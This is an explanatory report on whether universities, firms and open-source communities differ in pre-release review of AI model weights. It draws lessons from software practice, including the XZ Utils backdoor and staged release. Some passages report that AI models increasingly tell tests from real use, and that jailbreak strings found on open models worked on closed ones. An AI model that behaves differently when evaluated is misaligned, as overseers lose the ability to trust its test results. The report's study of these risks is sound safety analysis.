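# Do universities, firms and open-source communities differ in how carefully they review AI model weights before release?

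## What does it mean to review model weights carefully before release?

A trained AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, often billions of them. Training adjusts the weights until the model turns an input, such as a typed question, into a useful output. Anyone who has the weights and suitable computers can run the model and change it. Some developers keep the weights on their own machines and sell access to the model. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download from a public site, usually the Hugging Face Hub. Universities, companies and groups of volunteers all publish weights. Few researchers have directly studied whether all three check weights equally carefully before release, and the answer depends on what counts as a careful check.

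### What changes when the weights are public

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several levels of access to AI models. At the lowest, nobody outside the developer can use the model. At higher levels, customers use it through a chatbot or send it requests from their own software through an API, and some developers also let customers adapt the model through the API. The developer keeps the weights in all these cases. Open-weight release is the next level, followed by releases that add the training data and code. Only the highest level, with no limits on use, fully matches what programmers mean by "open source". Meta's Llama models, which people often call open source, come with a restrictive licence and without the training code.

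There are good reasons to publish weights. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so a small laboratory or a group working in a minority language may depend on adapting someone else's weights. Users can keep sensitive data on their own machines by running a model there. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), also notes that no provider can alter or withdraw a model that runs on the user's own hardware.

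That last advantage is also a risk, because a developer can't take back weights that people have downloaded. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI ran the model on its own servers, so it could restore the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had no means of recalling and which had over 3 million downloads a month when the paper was written. Hugging Face or another host can delete a model's page, and Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual misusers, but it doesn't remove copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere. A developer can also release a repaired version, but nobody has to install it.

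A company that serves a model from its own machines can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and close accounts, but it can do none of this for a copy on a private computer. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests and often put filters around them, but people who hold the weights can switch off the filters and undo the training.

Hardware costs limit how many people can use or misuse a model once its weights are published, but they don't give the developer back any control over those who can. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated that running Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model locally took at least eight high-end chips, which cost about $200,000 at early-2025 prices, not including servers. But renting computers is often easier than buying them, and some smaller models run on a personal computer.

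This makes review before release more important. A company that serves its own model can treat the launch as another test and correct the problems it finds, but a developer that releases weights can't recall them to fix what the review missed.

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. Estimates of it depend on which models count as existing. AISI found in 2026 that the best open-weight models it tested matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. A developer who counts those closed models will find that a new open model adds little risk, while one who counts only models that people can run without being monitored may find that it adds a good deal. Bengio and colleagues also stress that risk can accumulate over a series of releases, even if each developer truthfully reports only a small increase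 over the last one.

### Three types of institution, and the many mixtures

This report compares three types of institution. A university or research institute exists mainly to do research. A firm is a company whose managers control what it releases. An open-source community is a project run largely by volunteers or a loose collective, with no single employer in charge of its releases.

Many developers don't fit neatly into one of these categories. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) does research much as a university department might, but with salaried staff and no students to teach. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), lists it as "nonprofit", separate from both academia and industry. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, grew out of research at Tsinghua University, but the same survey lists the company and the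 university separately. BigScience, the consortium that built the language model BLOOM, could be placed in all three categories, because the firm Hugging Face coordinated it and its researchers came from universities and companies, many as volunteers.

Statistical sources use different rules to classify such cases. Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* (2026), which draws on the research group Epoch AI, uses the author affiliations on the paper that describes a model. If at least 30% of the authors come from industry and at least 30% from academia, the model counts as a collaboration. A paper with seven company authors and three university authors would therefore qualify, but one with eight and two would not. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) instead classifies the organisation, and puts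 nonprofits and community-driven collectives in a single category. This makes it harder to compare how carefully they review weights, because a funded institute and a volunteer project may decide on releases in quite different ways. Author counts show who did the work, but those people may not have had the power to stop the release.

Some people who release models belong to no institution. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reports that, among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, models from unaffiliated users accounted for 33.8% of downloads from the Hugging Face Hub, and those from international or online organisations for another 23.8%. A growing group of these uploaders compresses, adapts or repackages models that somebody else built. A lone uploader is not a community in the sense used here, and someone who only compresses a public model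 has a smaller decision to make than the developer who first published it.

### A checklist for care

Pre-release review means both the checks a developer makes before publishing weights and the decision whether to publish them. Seven things make such a review more careful.

1. A named body that can refuse release. This may be a board, a committee or one accountable person. A team that tests the model and passes its results to colleagues who have already fixed the launch date has only given advice.

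2. Dangerous-capability tests, which ask whether the model could materially help with serious harm such as a biological or cyber attack. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes three main methods: automated assessments, attempts by experts to draw harmful help out of the model, and trials that measure how much the model improves what people can do. Zhang also quotes a warning from the machine-learning professor David Krueger that present tests can reveal danger but cannot establish safety.

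3. A worst-case fine-tuning test. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new material. Since strangers will be able to retrain the model, a test of the version the developer means to publish can understate the danger. In a worst-case test the developer deliberately makes a private copy as dangerous as it can and measures that copy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes such testing among its priorities for open-weight models.

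4. Outside testers, whose standing does not depend on the launch. Bengio and colleagues mention giving auditors full access before release. Access and time matter a great deal here, because an outsider with a chat window and two days will find less than one with the weights and a month.

5. Criteria written beforehand, stating which results would delay or stop the release. Many large companies now write these as if-then rules: if the model passes a certain threshold, then a certain safeguard must be in place. A threshold set in advance is harder to move once the results are in. Zhang wants developers also to state, before they test, what sort of attacker they have in mind, including how skilled and how well funded, and compares this to the analysis plans that researchers in medicine and economics write before a trial.

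6. Staged release, in which access widens in steps with a decision at each one. A developer might begin with a few chosen testers and go on to a larger group with controlled access. The stages count only while the weights remain private, as there is nothing left to decide afterwards.

7. A published record that a reader could check. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) contains a useful template. (A model card is the document that usually accompanies a release.) It has fields for the size of the test set, the date, whether a human or another AI model judged the answers, whether the developer tested safety again after later rounds of training, and how much effort it takes to bypass the safeguards.

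Counting the checks a developer completes is a poor way to measure how careful its review was. A university that releases a model for identifying birds in photographs is not careless for skipping a bioweapons test. The review should be judged against the danger that the developer had reason to expect. The number of checks may also partly reflect the developer's budget, since writing down criteria costs almost nothing, whereas a trial with human participants requires recruits, supervision and funding.

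### A review and a report are different things

Most of this review happens in private, and outsiders see only the documentation. Casper and colleagues checked which safeguards were covered in the technical documents for a set of widely used open-weight models. Many safeguards were not mentioned, but they warn that this does not mean the developer did nothing. They suggest that developers may not be using the safeguards, may be using them without documenting it, or may be waiting for methods that work.

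Interviews suggest some reasons why information is missing from release reports. Reuel and colleagues scored 186 reports that developers issued at release and interviewed ten people from for-profit and nonprofit developers. One interviewee, from a company, said that firms leave out environmental costs because they do not want to look bad. Another said that developers often run evaluations only when doing so helps sell a product, affects business metrics or satisfies a regulator. A reader of the published documents cannot tell whether a developer withheld information or never did the evaluation.

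A long report is only weak evidence of careful review. Reuel and colleagues used a scale that runs from 0, for no evaluation reported, to 3, for enough detail to understand the evaluation properly. The scale does not rate the quality of the evaluation, so a full and honest account of a weak test could earn a 3. Their study covers topics such as bias, privacy and energy use but not biosecurity, which limits what it can show about tests for dangerous capabilities. Even a sound test may mislead. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a faultless report may describe behaviour that appears only during testing.

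The amount companies disclose can also change faster than their practices plausibly do. The Foundation Model Transparency Index grades AI companies on how much they reveal about their models. Stanford HAI gives average scores of 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, and a commentary from Fudan University reports a later fall from 58 to 40. These changes are weak evidence that the companies became much more careful within a year and then much less so.

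If a developer does not mention a test, that is still some evidence that it did not run one, and how much depends on how thoroughly it documents the rest of its work. A developer that describes its data, code and training runs in detail but says nothing about dangerous capabilities probably did not test for them. The same omission in a two-page announcement means very little. A specific claim, with a method and a result that others could try to reproduce, is better evidence than either omission.

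### What "predicts" would require

Institutional type predicts whether the developer of an open-weight model ran a worst-case fine-tuning test if knowing the type improves guesses about the test on average. Without the type, the best guess is the overall rate at which these developers run the test. Knowing the type therefore helps only if the rate for at least some types differs from the overall rate. In notation, P(C | T) must differ from P(C) for at least some types, where C is the test and T is the type.

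That standard is too easy to meet, because developer type is correlated with model capability. Firms build most of the powerful models, and developers of powerful models have more reason to test them. The invented figures below show how this could produce a misleading result.

| Invented releases | Firms that tested | Universities that tested |
|---|---|---|
| More capable models | 30 of 50 | 6 of 10 |
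| Less capable models | 1 of 10 | 5 of 50 |
| All models | 31 of 60 | 11 of 60 |

In the bottom row, firms look nearly three times as careful as universities, at 52% against 18%. Yet both test at the same rates within each level of capability, 60% for stronger models and 10% for weaker ones, so knowing who made a model adds nothing once its capability is known. A stricter standard is therefore that type should still help predict careful review among models of similar capability. With K for capability, P(C | T, K) must differ from P(C | K). Meeting this standard would not prove that being a firm or a university causes the difference, since money, legal duties or the habits of a few leaders might influence both an organization's type and its care.

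The real figures are more lopsided than the invented ones. Stanford HAI counted 95 notable AI models in 2025, of which 87 came from industry, one from academia, five from collaborations between the two and two from elsewhere. The list is not a complete count of open-weight models, because it includes closed models and Epoch AI's staff select entries by hand for technical advances, historical significance or high citation rates. But it suggests that universities seldom release a model that can fairly be compared with a leading firm's. A comparison at equal capability therefore has to rely on few cases, and one unusual developer can skew the result.

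## How do universities, firms and open-source projects decide to release ordinary software?

Ordinary software offers many more cases to compare than model weights, because universities, firms and open-source communities have published it for decades. Projects can check software at two points. In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed change, often only a few dozen lines long, before or soon after it is added to the shared code. Later, in the release decision, a person or group judges whether the accumulated changes are ready for the public. A project can be strict about one check and casual about the other. Researchers have measured code review much more thoroughly than release decisions.

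### Firms

Google reviews essentially every code change in the same way. A programmer uploads the change to an internal review tool, automated checks run on it, and a colleague reads it and asks for corrections. The change normally goes in only after someone responsible for that part of the code approves it. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) studied the logs of about 9 million changes reviewed at the company from January 2014 to July 2016. The median change altered 24 lines, had one reviewer and cleared review in under four hours.

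Code review is only partly meant to catch dangerous mistakes. One of Google's first employees told Sadowski and colleagues that the company introduced it mainly to make programmers write code that others could understand. All 44 engineers surveyed thought code review was valuable in general, but only two said the comments on their latest change had found a bug. The study mostly left out the work of Google's specialist security reviewers.

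In the early 2000s, Microsoft built a separate security process called the Security Development Lifecycle. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes its steps. Developers first work out how an attacker might misuse the product. They then scan the code with automated tools, feed the program malformed input to see whether it fails, and reread the riskiest parts of the code. Two to six months before the product is finished, a central security team that did not write it does a Final Security Review. The team interviews the developers and rechecks bugs they had dismissed as irrelevant to security. It also considers whether the product could withstand attacks recently reported on similar software. For a major version, the team tries to break in, sometimes with outside contractors.

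Lipner and Howard say that this review gives developers and top management a picture of how well the product is likely to resist attack, rather than a simple pass or fail. If the reviewers find a pattern of flaws, the developers should go back to the stage where the flaws got through, not just patch the ones found. Managers apparently keep the final decision, though the review did change the default settings in Windows Server 2003. Microsoft also matched the process to the risk. In 2005 it was making the process mandatory for software that handled personal data, ran in organisations or connected to a network, but not for a stand-alone game for young children.

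The early results were encouraging. Microsoft issued fewer serious security bulletins for Windows Server 2003 in its first year than for Windows 2000, which it had developed without the process. Lipner and Howard, who both worked for Microsoft, thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions. Windows Server 2003 may also have differed from Windows 2000 in many ways besides its security review.

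Microsoft now also releases software gradually. The team that built a feature gets it first, followed by all Microsoft employees, then outside users who have signed up for early versions, and finally everyone else. The company monitors its services afterwards so it can respond to faults that its reviewers missed.

Google's *Getting Approval*, a public copy of an internal guide with parts that date from 2020, tells employees to register a planned release and show the code to several reviewers. The reviewers look for trade secrets, such as the workings of Google's ranking systems, and ask whether publication would help users and not only competitors. They also check patents, privacy, other people's licences and national laws. Machine-learning code, data and trained models get an additional review against Google's AI Principles. The employee's manager decides whether to release the project,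 or passes a larger one to a director or vice-president.

Google encourages these managers to approve a release unless they have a good reason not to. Some staff who write sample code for existing products can give the manager's approval themselves. For compiled software, Google's *License Review for Shipping Products* also requires a licence check for every version, or at least once a month if versions come out more often. Much of this protects Google from lawsuits and from giving away something valuable, and a reviewer could do all of it well without considering how a stranger might misuse the code.

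### Open-source projects

The Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts many volunteer projects, has unusually explicit rules for releasing software. Its *Release Policy* defines a release as anything a project publishes beyond the people developing it. The project's management committee votes on each release, normally over at least 72 hours so that volunteers in every time zone can take part. A release needs at least three votes in favour from committee members and more votes for than against.

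Before voting yes, each committee member must download the source code onto their own hardware, check the cryptographic signatures that show who made the package, compile the code and test the result. They must also confirm that the package meets Apache's other requirements, which are mostly about licences. The policy contains nothing like Microsoft's threat modelling or attempted break-ins.

At the Apache Software Foundation, one committee member can veto a change to the code by giving a technical reason, but nobody can veto a release. The foundation expects a project to cancel the release vote if someone finds a serious problem, though in most cases the release manager, who prepares the package, makes the final decision. The vote also serves a legal purpose by making publication an act of the foundation, which can then protect the volunteers who wrote the code. Departures from the release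 policy could raise the foundation's insurance premiums.

Release rules still differ between projects within the foundation. Apache Cassandra, a database project, lets a single committee member block a release. In new projects, the members vote on each release first, and then the Apache Incubator, which supervises these projects, must also vote to approve it.

Debian, a volunteer project, assembles thousands of programs into a complete operating system. Its maintainers upload new versions to a collection called "unstable". Each version moves automatically to another collection, "testing", after two to ten days if it introduces no new release-critical bugs and causes no automated tests to fail. A release-critical bug is serious enough to keep a program out of the finished system. Debian's *Release Critical Issues for trixie* lists examples such as data loss, security holes and faults that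 make a program mostly unusable.

Debian allows fewer changes as a release approaches. For trixie, its 2025 version, it stopped accepting large or disruptive changes on 15 March and new programs on 15 April. From 15 May the release team reviewed every change to the most important programs by hand, and from 27 July it reviewed every change to any program this way. Throughout, Debian automatically removed less important programs that had release-critical bugs, and after 15 April it did not allow removed programs back in.

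Debian exempts its most important programs from automatic removal, so a serious bug in one of them can delay the whole system. Under Debian's *Policies Overview*, the project must fix such a bug, remove the program or delay the release. But the *Glossary* adds that the project can explicitly waive a bug, and the release managers can make other exceptions as they see fit. The volunteers who run Debian can therefore stop a release or let a program through despite a serious bug.

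Linux, the core of many operating systems, relies more on personal trust. Its developers send proposed changes, called patches, to public mailing lists, where others comment on them. The maintainer of each part of the system passes the good ones upwards. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *How the development process works*, only Linus Torvalds, who started the project, can add patches to the main version. He can't read them all, so in one release he directly chose 112 of more than 9,500 patches. For the rest, he generally trusted the maintainers, who in turn trusted the people below them.

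Torvalds accepts new features for about two weeks in each cycle. For the next six to ten weeks, he publishes a test version, or release candidate, roughly once a week while developers focus on fixing faults, especially regressions, meaning things that used to work and no longer do. Most releases still go out with a handful of known regressions because, according to the documentation, a long delay would let more changes pile up and cause more regressions in the next release. This makes sense only because Linux developers can issue a corrected version soon afterwards, as they did for version 5.2 a week after its release.

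### Universities

Universities usually leave the decision to the research group that wrote the code. The group may have no release manager or separate testing team, and the release may consist of a doctoral student uploading files on the day a journal accepts the paper.

A university's technology-transfer office, which handles patents and licences, may also want to know who owns the code and whether it could earn money. Funders and journals often push researchers to publish their code, because other scientists need it to check the results. None of them has much reason to ask whether publication could be dangerous.

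In the United States, federal rules require ethics boards to review research on human subjects, meaning living people whom researchers study by interacting with them or by using identifiable private information about them. Under the same rules, boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying new knowledge among the risks they weigh. A board might therefore closely review the interviews used to develop a piece of software and never consider what the public could do with the software.

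Eisty and Carver (2022) interviewed and surveyed people who develop research software. Most valued code review, but they did it informally and less often than programmers in industry or on open-source projects. In *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025), Malik, Carver and Eisty repeated the survey with 61 research software engineers, who specialize in building software for scientists. 84% reviewed code at least once a week, and 85% strongly agreed that review is important. Time was the obstacle they mentioned most.

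The 61 respondents are probably keener on code review than most academics who write code, because Malik and colleagues recruited them partly through professional societies and newsletters that promote good software practice. The researchers also couldn't calculate a response rate. But the survey shows that a university can have regular code review if it employs people whose job includes doing it. Many respondents worked on teams of one to five full-time staff, so regular review doesn't necessarily require a large organisation.

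Trisovic, Lau and colleagues (2021), in *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution*, tested whether code published by researchers would run. They downloaded 2,109 sets of research files from a repository at Harvard, containing 9,078 programs in R, a language popular with statisticians. They ran the programs on a clean machine under three versions of R, and 74% crashed. Many failed for trivial reasons, such as looking for a folder that existed only on the author's computer. After software automatically corrected some common mistakes, 56% still crashed.

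A crash doesn't prove that the published result was wrong, and these percentages leave out the many programs that ran out of time. Most of the programs were short scripts written for a single paper. Still, running the code once on another computer would have exposed many of these faults, but apparently nobody had done so. Trisovic and colleagues also found no use of the standard R tools for testing code.

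The journals in the study with the strictest code-sharing policies had the highest share of programs that ran. Several journals only encouraged authors to share their code, while the *American Journal of Political Science* checked that the code reproduced the results before publishing a paper. More careful researchers may have chosen the stricter journals, but it is also plausible that authors tidy their code when they know someone will run it.

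### Two tests of open-source review

In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota sent Linux maintainers a few small patches under false names. The patches seemed to fix minor bugs, but some would have introduced security flaws. Wu and Lu wanted to test whether an attacker could get such flaws past reviewers, and said they had taken care that none reached the finished code. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board later examined the patches and concluded that maintainers had caught or ignored every faulty one.

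Wu and Lu had not asked their university's ethics board beforehand, because they did not think of the work as research on people. They went to the board after other researchers criticised the project, and it agreed that this was not human research. That decision is hard to reconcile with an experiment that depended on deceiving maintainers and using up their time. Even if the board had treated the maintainers as human subjects, its role would have been to protect them, not the millions of people who run Linux.

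In April 2021 another member of the same research group submitted patches that looked useless. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of Linux, then stopped accepting work from anyone at the University of Minnesota. Wu and Lu withdrew their paper. Kernel developers rechecked 435 earlier changes from the university and found that the great majority were sound but 39 needed fixing. Those 39 had passed ordinary review, which shows that reviewers miss honest mistakes too.

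The second case, which went much further, involved XZ Utils, a small compression program that most versions of Linux include. For years Lasse Collin maintained it alone and without pay. From late 2021 a contributor using the name Jia Tan sent helpful patches, while other accounts, probably fake, complained that Collin was too slow and pressed for a new maintainer. Collin gradually shared control, and Tan began to publish releases. In February and March 2024 Tan released two versions with a hidden backdoor, which could have let an attacker take over many of the machines that ran them.

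Tan disguised the harmful code as test data. The instructions that activated it were in the package that users downloaded but not in the public repository, where other programmers would normally read changes. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor in late March because remote logins were taking about half a second too long. Debian had already accepted the new versions into its unstable and testing collections, but not into its stable system.

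XZ Utils required no release vote or second approval, and the attacker, Tan, published the package. A rule like Apache's would have required two more people to build and test each version. They might well have missed the backdoor, since it was very well hidden, but Tan would have had more people to deceive. None of Debian's checks found the backdoor, but its slow release schedule kept the new versions from most Debian users long enough for somebody to notice the problem by luck.

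### How much does institutional type predict?

*Convergent Software Peer Review Practices* (Rigby and Bird, 2013) provides the best comparison of firms with open-source communities. It covers three projects at Microsoft, one at the chipmaker AMD and two open-source projects led by Google. It compares these with six established open-source projects, including Linux and Apache's web server, and with older records from the telecoms firm Lucent, where programmers held formal inspection meetings. The table adds later figures for Google from Sadowski and colleagues.

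| Code | Run by | Median length of a review | Median lines in a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's main code | Firm | Under 4 hours | 24 |
| Microsoft's Bing, Office and SQL Server | Firm | 15 to 20 hours | Between 44 and 263 |
| AMD project | Firm | 17.5 hours | 44 |
| Chrome OS and Android | Firm, as open source | 16 to 21 hours | 78 and 44 |
| Linux, Apache and similar projects | Community | A few hours to a day | 11 to 32 |
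| Lucent inspections, 1990s | Firm | 10 days | 263 |

The modern firms and the communities review changes in similar ways. Most have a median of two reviewers per change; the exception is Google, which has one. Google's changes are about as small as those in the community projects. Lucent in the 1990s worked quite differently from every later firm in the table. Rigby and Bird took the similarity between the modern firms and the communities as a sign that programmers in very different settings had arrived at similar habits because those habits worked.

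The comparison is limited because both studies left out changes that nobody had reviewed, so we can't tell from them how often code skipped review. Microsoft's review tool at the time let programmers add unapproved code, although individual teams had their own rules. Communities also choose reviewers differently. Rigby, German and colleagues found in *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects* that experts there concentrate on changes in their own area. This probably produces well-informed reviews, but code that no expert finds interesting may get little attention. The community projects studied were also large and successful, unlike XZ Utils, which had one maintainer.

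Defect counts don't clearly distinguish open-source from private code either. Coverity, a company that sold code-scanning tools, reported 0.59 defects per thousand lines in open-source code for 2013 and 0.72 in its customers' private code. In 2012 the figures were 0.69 and 0.68. The developers in both groups had agreed to let Coverity scan their code, so they were probably more careful than average. A scanner also finds only certain kinds of mistake.

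Knowing whether a firm or a community reviews a large, established program helps very little in judging how carefully the code is reviewed. Knowing that a university group wrote the code helps more, because other people are less likely to have read it regularly. But the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Eisty and Carver surveyed only people who write research software, so their comparison with industry has to rely on other people's studies. Trisovic and colleagues had no matching collection of scripts from firms.

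The type of organization is a better guide to who decides on a release than to how careful they will be. In a firm, a manager usually decides, with advice from lawyers and security staff. Communities may use a vote, a release team or one trusted person, and in a university the software's authors normally decide. Care varies within each type. Debian spends months preparing a release, which its volunteers can delay, while one person could publish XZ Utils alone. Microsoft exempted some games from a process that it required for server software, and some journals run an author's code while others never open it.

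The purpose of the code may explain part of the gap between universities and both firms and open-source projects. An early Google employee told Sadowski and colleagues that code review marked the company's move from research code, which programmers write quickly to try out an idea, to code that others would have to maintain. By that account, Google once worked rather like a university group. None of these studies compares academic code with the experimental code that firms write for their own researchers, which would be a fairer comparison.

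## Which software release habits still work when a release cannot be undone?

Linux can ship with known faults because a corrected version soon follows, and Debian can waive a serious bug and fix it later. Nobody can correct model weights this way once other people have copies, so a software release habit is useful for weights only if it does not depend on later fixes.

### Release early and let many people find the faults

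The best-known defence of early release is *Release Early, Release Often*, a late-1990s essay in which the programmer Eric Raymond tried to explain why Linux worked so well. The older custom was for a small team to hunt for bugs for six months or more between releases. Linus Torvalds treated his users as fellow developers and released new versions constantly, around 1991 sometimes more than one a day. Raymond argued that with enough people looking, someone will soon notice almost any fault and someone else will see how to fix it, which he summarised as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He added that developers who release often have less to lose when a bad version gets out.

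*Increased security through open source* (2008) applies similar reasoning to security. Different users find different bugs and can patch the code themselves, and the paper cites evidence that patches come out almost twice as fast for open-source software as for closed software.

All this works only if, after the release, somebody well-meaning finds the fault, a repair exists, and the people at risk want it and install it. Even with ordinary software, people who have every reason to want a fix often don't install it. Log4j is a free library that many Java programs use to record what they are doing. According to Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk*, developers downloaded it nearly 300 million times in 2025, and about 13% of those downloads still contained Log4Shell, a severe flaw that had been fixed almost four years earlier. One system can account for many downloads, so this isn't a count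 of vulnerable machines.

Publishing a repaired model doesn't stop an attacker from misusing the original unless the attacker switches to the new version, whereas a Log4j patch protects the company that installs it, whatever attackers do. Suppose a developer publishes a model, and a month later an outside researcher discovers that a little retraining makes it useful for producing a dangerous virus. The developer trains and publishes a safer version, and hospitals, companies and hobbyists switch to it. Someone who wants the virus keeps the old file, which works as well as before without any contact with the developer. If the researcher announced the discovery publicly, that person also knows which file to keep.

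Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argue in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that harmless users, as well as malicious ones, may avoid safety updates. Software patches usually make a program work better, but safety updates often stop a model from doing something that people liked. For the same reason, users may not report flaws they find.

Stability AI released version 2 of its open-weight image generator, Stable Diffusion, in November 2022. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint*, found the images noticeably better but called the company's choices controversial. The Decoder reported protests over the removal of nude images. Stability AI's head, Emad Mostaque, replied that users could fine-tune the model on such material themselves. He also said no critic had given a comprehensible reason for publishing a model that included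 both nudity and images of children. Users who were still unhappy could keep using version 1.

### Faulty tools and dangerous ones

Log4Shell was an accidental flaw, and the library can still keep records without it. A model that helps someone alter a virus may have no flaw. Its developer intended it to learn biology well, and the same knowledge makes it useful to people developing vaccines, so removing the danger may also remove some of the value. Casper and colleagues describe some success in keeping dangerous biology out of models by filtering their training data. They consider it an open question whether filtering can work where harmful and useful skills are closely intertwined, as in attacking and defending computers.

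Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask when publishing dangerous knowledge helps defenders more than attackers. Publishing software flaws tends to favour defenders, because attackers would often have found the flaw anyway, programmers can usually write a complete fix within weeks, and automatic updates can spread it. Publishing flaws in physical locks is less favourable to defenders because they are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system.

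Shevlane and Dafoe think many misuses of AI are more like the locks. In one case they describe, criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive over the telephone. The criminals exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice, which no update can change. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will, on balance, make misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They weigh only the effects on misuse, so a publication that makes misuse worse could still do more good than harm overall.

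Outsiders who have the weights can still find many problems. Seger and colleagues think openness helps most with complicated ones, such as abilities that appear only after clever prompting or retraining, sometimes many months after release. It helps less with simple bugs, which a company can often find by paying outsiders to report them. But publishing weights doesn't make the complicated problems much easier to fix, because researchers understand so little of what happens inside large models that they often can't repair such problems completely.

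Early release works much as Raymond described for many ordinary faults in models. If a model mistranslates Welsh or gives bad tax advice, the people it harms will gladly switch to a better version.

Code review has a more basic difficulty, because reading a model's weights won't reveal what it has learned. A reviewer at Google can study 24 altered lines, but retraining can alter billions of weights at once. Apache's rule that voters must build the software themselves has no affordable equivalent. Seger and colleagues estimated that the largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, while the hardware to run it rented for about $4 an hour. A volunteer could afford to test how such a model behaves, but not to retrain it to check that it came from the stated data and code.

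### What carries over

Debian applies its written list of release-critical bugs before release, so a similar list would work for weights too, though it would have to name dangerous abilities as well as faults. *Responsibility follows control* (2026), by Dries Buytaert, the founder of the website software Drupal, contains a possible starting point. Buytaert would let a government block a release only if it had clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing models and tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. A developer could ask itself the same two questions before testing begins.

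The question of whether blocking a release would help is easy to abuse, since any developer can say that somebody else will soon publish something similar. Shevlane and Dafoe would leave that argument out and have researchers ask which decision they would like the whole field to make.

A release manager with the power to refuse a release is more useful for model weights than for open-source software. Anyone who disagrees with a refusal at Debian can publish the public code under another name, but outsiders can't publish weights they have never had. A bad release of weights is also permanent, while a needless delay lasts weeks or months. That is a reason to let one well-founded objection stop a release, as Apache Cassandra does and most Apache projects do not. Still, a refusal binds only one developer. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that without a common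 standard, another company can freely publish the kind of model that the first judged too dangerous.

Linux's practice of publishing release candidates has to be changed for model weights, because Torvalds gives test versions to everybody, and doing that with weights would be the release itself. Seger and colleagues suggest putting successively larger versions of a model behind an API, watching how people use and misuse each one, and adding safeguards before the next. If the developer has to add many safeguards, this strongly suggests that open release would lead to misuse, because users could remove them all. Casper and colleagues note that a developer who lets testers fine-tune the model at this stage will usually not want to restrict what they train it on, since the aim is to see realistic misuse.

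Staging a release makes people who would benefit from the model wait, and competitors may win customers in the meantime. Giving the weights themselves to selected testers also risks a leak. In 2023 Meta shared its first LLaMA model with researchers it approved case by case, and somebody leaked the weights within about a week.

Publishing a record of each release decision still works when a release cannot be undone, because it doesn't depend on fixing the model later. Some people who otherwise distrust restrictions also support such records. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary favouring openness by default, accepts that governments could, if necessary, require leading developers to get an outside evaluation before release and document a considered decision. A public record for weights would have to withhold more than a public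 bug list does. It could state the criteria, the result and who decided, but a full account of how testers drew out a dangerous ability might serve as instructions.

### The embargo

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, someone who finds a software flaw tells the maker privately before telling the public. Buytaert writes that Drupal's security team keeps a reported flaw secret while it prepares a fix, then publishes the fix and a warning together so that site owners have a fair chance to protect themselves.

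In 2019, OpenAI withheld the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2, calling this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a phrase from computer security. Aaron Gokaslan, one of two Brown University master's students who built and published their own copy, told Shevlane and Dafoe that software embargoes often last only about a month, whereas OpenAI's lasted several.

A software embargo can be short because it ends when the patch is ready. If the danger is what a model can do, defenders have to use the embargo to strengthen defences outside the model. This could work well against cyber attacks. A developer could give the model to the makers of widely used software, who would use it to find and fix flaws in their own products before the weights became public. Potential victims would then have to install the patches, as in ordinary disclosure, though the Log4j figures suggest that many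 would be slow to do so.

Embargoes are much less promising for biology. In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that capable models may let people quickly turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons, while a defence would take several years in the best case. An embargo of a few months would give defenders little of the time they need.

The traditional practice of warning developers privately before publishing a flaw still suits flaws that developers can fix. Researchers used two open models to find strings of characters that made models obey harmful requests, and Seger and colleagues report that the strings also worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Those companies could repair the versions they served, so an early private warning would have been useful to them.

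### The case for openness

More than 230 companies and organisations have signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter in favour of publishing weights. They include Google, Meta, OpenAI, the Linux Foundation and EleutherAI, a research group that began as an online volunteer community. Evidently, some firms and some communities both support openness.

The signatories accept that developers cannot control weights after release. They argue that closed models are not safe by default, because intruders can breach them, customers can misuse them, and they can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They say open-source software showed that transparency can be more secure than obscurity, and that people who can examine a model will find its weaknesses and build safeguards. They add that defenders need models of comparable ability because attackers already use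 advanced AI, and that if a few companies hold all the best models, everyone else depends on a few points of failure.

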